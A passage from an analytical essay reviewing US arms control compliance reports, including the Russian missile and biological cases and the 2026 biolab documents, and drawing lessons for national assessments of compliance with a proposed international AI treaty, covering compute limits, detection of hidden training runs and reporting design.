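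The federation also examined a three-and-a-half-page section on the 1991–92 pledges by American and Russian presidents to cut shorter-range nuclear weapons. In it, officials faulted Russia for failing to keep part of its pledge but did not mention that a planned American sea-launched missile would, in the federation's view, break the American pledge.

In April 2019 Reuters reported that intelligence officials and some State Department staff thought the new edition slanted its assessment of Iran for political ends. The department had posted an unclassified version and then taken it down. Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how good the objections were, but the complaint resembles the documented split over Cuba.

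Defenders have two good replies. The first is that publishing how the United States learned something can cause it to lose the source, which SWP accepts as a reason for withholding evidence on the Chinese case. The second is that vague wording can be accurate. Even if "unclear" is of little help to a senator, analysts should say it when they don't know whether Cuba has a programme.

The replies don't answer every criticism. The INF case shows that officials could release much more than they first did, and the extra detail made the finding easier to assess. Honest uncertainty also doesn't easily explain the changes in the Russian biological finding. In 2005 officials said that Russia had an offensive programme, by 2012 they found it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, and later they again found a violation. They should have explained both reversals.

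Delays have also caused problems. The August 2005 edition, the first since June 2003, covered events only up to the start of 2004. Officials said they had wanted a more robust report and had been busy with Libya's disarmament. Because of the cut-off date, the 2005 edition contained little about how that disarmament had gone. Loftis blamed the pandemic for the delay to the 2020 edition.

### What a finding leads to

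The record is poor if, as the Cold War strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961, what matters after detection is whether the violator still gains. DiNanno quoted Iklé approvingly in Geneva.

The INF finding led to more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials and six expert meetings. The United States also put two Russian entities on a trade blacklist and began researching a missile of its own, as the treaty allowed. Russia kept the 9M729 and had fielded several battalions by the end of 2018. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the withdrawal freed Russia to deploy more such missiles legally. DiNanno argues that Russian cheating had made the treaty a one-sided restraint, and he said in February 2026 that American missiles in the range the treaty covered were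 near deployment.

The response on biological weapons has been more limited. By the State Department's account, it consisted of sanctions without talks in 2024. Sanctions may raise the cost of a weapons programme, but they do not get anyone into the institute at Sergiyev Posad, and without talks Russia has no occasion to explain what the building is for.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the main counterexample, since the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The finding alone would probably not have brought this about. The violation was also visible, the United States pressed the issue for years, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations.

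The charge against China could have a larger effect than any of these. SWP notes that the American testing moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. It argues that a general return to testing would help China and Russia more, because the United States has far more data from past explosions.

### The laboratory documents of June 2026

Russia has long accused the United States of running military biological work in former Soviet countries. On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced what she called new evidence of American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. A week later Russia's Defence Ministry cited her announcement as further evidence that Ukraine had violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents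 support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

The original text, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), does not support that. It alleged that officials had hidden the funding and that some laboratories had done risky research on dangerous pathogens with little oversight, and it warned that Russia might attack or seize a laboratory in Ukraine. It did not allege that anyone was developing weapons, and it did not mention the BWC.

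The accompanying slides, which ODNI (2026) released with heavy redactions, give a little more detail. According to the slides, the United States built or supported over 40 laboratories in Ukraine, some of which held pathogens left from the Soviet weapons programme. The germs listed include anthrax, plague and Ebola. One slide mentions a Russian accusation that the United States did weapons work in a basement laboratory, but the readable text does not endorse it. Another slide gives the cost of four laboratories, between about $1.7 million and $3.5 million each. Its source for the permit status of two of them is an embassy website, so at least some of the supposedly hidden information was public.

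Holding such germs does not by itself break the BWC. Russia would need evidence of a hostile purpose, and the readable slides contain none. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, pointed out that none of the material came from a finished intelligence product and argued that it did not support Gabbard's allegations. Ukraine denied the allegations and said it complies with the BWC.

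## What could an assessment of AI compliance copy, and what should it change?

No AI agreement appears to require governments to report on one another's compliance. Researchers have proposed ways to verify an AI agreement, and most of these rely partly on national intelligence agencies. But the main proposals don't discuss compliance reports at length, and they don't specify who would turn the intelligence into a public finding, in what terms, or how often.

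### The nearest design

The closest design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute fears that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and the treaty aims to stop anyone from building it. It would ban any training run (the computation that sets a model's internal parameters) above 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would have to be at a declared and monitored site.

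A new treaty body would collect declarations and inspection results. Under Article X, the United States and China would also each run an "independent verification effort" built on their intelligence agencies, and the treaty body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. American analysts would have far more information than they have under the BWC, including chip registers that each country updates every 90 days.

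These national efforts could decide the hardest cases. The treaty's Executive Council starts with only the United States and China as members and acts by consensus, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory and, apparently, a formal finding against itself. In a dispute between the two, the only finding available might be a national one, as with the BWC. But Article XII lets a government act on "credible evidence" of a serious breach, if necessary by sabotaging or bombing data centres. A doubtful charge like the one against Cuba, which led to arguments in the Senate, could therefore lead to a war under this draft.

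*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Intelligence can work without the other side's cooperation. States have spent decades building their own agencies, whereas letting an international body spy would expose them to new risks. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than by itself. Baker and colleagues still rate the effectiveness of this layer as unclear, and note that third parties would struggle to check it.

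They suggest that states with weaker agencies could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States to catch China, and China to catch the United States, because each has an interest in doing so. This argument is reasonable for detection but weaker for reporting. The third country would have to trust that Washington was not exaggerating or keeping quiet to protect a source or a trade deal, and that the two powers had not agreed to overlook each other's breaches. It could not easily check, because the draft guarantees unfiltered data only to those two.

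### A suspected secret training run

Suppose American analysts suspect that China has secretly trained a model above the 10^24 limit. Assume that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed at standard precision. The run then needs:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would finish in a month, while the 16 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites would take five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the 16 chips, because they assume a faster, lower-precision number format and 50% utilisation. At their rate, a thousand chips would take 12 days.

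They think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips. They say it is unclear whether the services could find one with 1,000 chips, and they expect real difficulty below 100. It is therefore uncertain whether the services would find a data centre used for a month-long run on 1,000 chips. Such a run is also smaller than the activity Baker and colleagues set out to verify, which they define as thousands of chips working for multiple months.

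The compliance report's grades would sort the possible evidence roughly as follows, taking each item alone.

| Evidence | The training run itself | Other treaty duties |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse uses far more power than its stated business needs | No finding | No finding |
| A shell company bought 1,000 chips that never appeared on the register | Concern | Violation if they form one cluster; concern if nobody knows where they are |
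| An engineer describes the run but has no documents | Concern | Concern |
| The engineer supplies logs that analysts can authenticate | Violation | Violation, for failing to declare the run |
| China vetoes an inspection in the Council | No finding | No finding, since the draft permits a veto |
| China agrees to an inspection, then refuses entry | Concern | Violation of the duty to give access within 24 hours |

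The last column shows an advantage the draft has over the BWC. The draft makes declarations legally binding, so hiding a large cluster is a violation even if nobody can establish what the chips computed. Chip records also limit how serious a violation could have been. If the 1,000 chips arrived a week ago, they cannot have finished the run under either set of assumptions.

Several of these pieces of evidence together could justify a finding of violation that none would justify alone, but only if they are independent. An engineer's account adds very little if the engineer learned about the chips from the same leaked invoice that the analysts have.

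A concern should also lead to some action. Baker and colleagues list escalating responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and partial penalties. A shutdown would rule out a continuing violation on declared clusters, but it would have a high economic cost and would not stop a violation on hidden clusters.

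The compliance report is least suitable as a model in its timing. If it comes out in April and covers the previous calendar year, it appears between 3 and 15 months after the events. A training run that lasted from 1 to 30 March 2027 would appear in the April 2028 edition, more than a year later. By then the developer could have copied the trained model many times. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and university AI officer, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that detection after training and copying provides information but no warning.

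The draft treaty's procedure is much faster. An accused government must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, while the CWC allows ten days for clarification. If analysts raised the matter on 10 March, an answer would be due by 15 March, about halfway through the run. But they would have to notice the run by 10 March, and the Council would still have to agree to any inspection.

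### How far the likeness goes

A large training cluster is easier to see than a biological laboratory because it needs power, cooling, networking and thousands of chips from a concentrated supply chain. It is much harder to see what the cluster is used for. Daley compares a cluster to a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, since one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

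Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting operations. Under their draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. An analyst applying the 10^24 limit would not need to know the purpose of a run, whereas American officials in the Iranian biological case have to judge what a government intends to do with lawful research. But a careless company and a secret state programme would get the same label. The draft also bans some research into more efficient AI methods, which a few people might do on ordinary computers, and to enforce that ban an assessor would again have to judge the purpose of laboratory work.

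Algorithmic progress causes a different problem, because it lets developers train more capable models within the same limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, training a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22. Sixteen chips could do that in about three weeks.

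The old rate may also be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate is of capability rather than training efficiency, but it makes the threefold figure a risky basis for a treaty.

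The draft's research ban tries to slow this progress. The head of the treaty body could also change the limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. An assessor would have to judge each run against the limit in force at the time, and should state separately whether that limit still prevents what it was meant to prevent. Otherwise, the assessor could find every country in compliance each year while the danger grew.

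### Secrets and "adequate" verification

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and did not come from seismology. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

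He expects the same argument over AI. Governments would have to decide how small a hidden run they must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of a treaty could demand that inspectors be able to detect a 17-chip cluster, then call the treaty unverifiable when nobody could. Whoever writes a national assessment would face the same choice each time they decided whether evidence was good enough. It would help to publish a standard before the first accusation.

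Daley also warns about exposing secrets. Data on chip inventories, outages and utilisation can reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a leading company organises its research. Better analysis of the data produces more evidence about compliance, but it also uncovers more secrets. A government that fears this exposure will share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads critics abroad to demand more access.

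His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what information left the site. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

This appears to conflict with Article X, which forbids the treaty body to filter what it gives the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for that rule, since neither government would trust a summary. But if the body must pass everything it learns about an American company to Chinese intelligence, the company will lobby to tell it very little. The two ideas are compatible if inspectors collect little and share all of it. The draft partly does this, for example by barring inspectors from removing data from training facilities.

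### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China would sign a treaty in order to cheat, while American law would make American companies obey it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They also think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny chips, manufacturing tools and expertise to China and its allies. They cite the April 2025 compliance report only in a footnote, as evidence that Russia breaks its agreements.

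*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that countries could probably verify many AI agreements, even at short notice, if they had enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored side, and that inspectors in data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods need years of development. They prefer to track chips from the factory because covert data centres may be hard to find. The nuclear record is better than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

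Dodge and Hochberg's alternative relies on much of the same monitoring. They say computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, but they also want to control where the chips go, including chips already sold. Smuggling that defeats a chip register would also defeat an export ban, and they acknowledge current enforcement has gaps.

Dodge and Hochberg's political argument is harder to answer. They say the necessary political will is never going to exist, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume it, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. American cheating would also be easier to expose than Chinese cheating, because American society is more open. And the missile case supports Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism, since the United States caught Russia cheating and Russia kept the missile.

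Political conditions also affect how much verification a treaty gets. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the intensity of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The BWC got about 19 and the 1991 START treaty about 59. They attribute outliers like the BWC to the politics of the negotiations more than to the danger of the weapons. An AI treaty with many members and little shared political will could easily end up near the BWC's score, and its members would then have to judge compliance mostly through national assessments.

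### What to copy

The fixed grades are worth keeping, because they force officials to choose between asserting a breach and admitting doubt. An AI version should also record whether a concern comes from uncertain facts or uncertain law. A dispute over whether several small training runs count as one is very different from a suspicion about a hidden building. Recording this would, however, reveal more to the accused government about what analysts know.

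The rule that issues stay in the report until someone resolves them would also be useful. Without it, a government could quietly drop an awkward case during trade talks. The list would get long, and some entries would concern obsolete chips or limits that had since changed. Officials should be able to close such cases, but only if they publish the reason.

Self-assessment would be harder for AI than for weapons. The US government owned its chemical stockpile and could count it, but private companies do most of the leading AI work. A government certifying its own compliance would depend on what those companies disclosed.

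In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic, an AI company, that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A government that relied on the company's report could have certified compliance in good faith and been wrong. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's published account, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers.

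To assess its own compliance honestly, a government would therefore need legal powers to obtain company records and officials able to understand them. Companies would have to spend staff time on this and accept some risk of leaks. METR's terms also allowed it to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. A national assessment could do the same for each finding without revealing what was redacted.

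### What to change

The most urgent change is to report faster. A yearly report could remain as the full record, but officials should send a notice within days of finding a serious question. Quick notices will produce more false alarms, and violators may learn from them what to hide. The first notice should probably be private, as in the Scher draft, with publication following if the answer is unsatisfactory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, because states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. No state would then have to make an accusation, but a badly set trigger could send inspectors to innocent sites every week.

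Each finding should also carry a confidence level, preferably a range such as 60 to 80%. This would make up for the breadth of the word "concern", and outsiders could later check how often findings in that range turned out to be right. In the dispute over the alleged Chinese nuclear test, officials would have had to state how sure they were. But an accused government will cite the stated uncertainty in its defence, and a sudden rise in confidence could reveal that the United States had acquired a new source.

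Daley suggests giving sensitive technical assessments to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep methods secret but publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. He proposes this for tests of what monitoring can detect, but a similar panel could review disputed findings. Its conclusions would be harder to dismiss as propaganda than either government's. But it would need access to secrets that intelligence agencies hate to share, and either side could stall it by objecting to its members. Pay would make recruitment difficult too. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

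Finally, there should be more than one assessor. The Scher draft already has two, but they are rivals, and each will discount what the other publishes. A group of other countries could produce a third assessment, provided the treaty gave it the same data. This would cost money, and conflicting findings would help a violator deny the violation. Matching findings could also mislead if the third group got most of its intelligence from Washington, as NATO's smaller members may have done on the Russian missile. Each assessor should therefore state how much of its evidence it collected itself.
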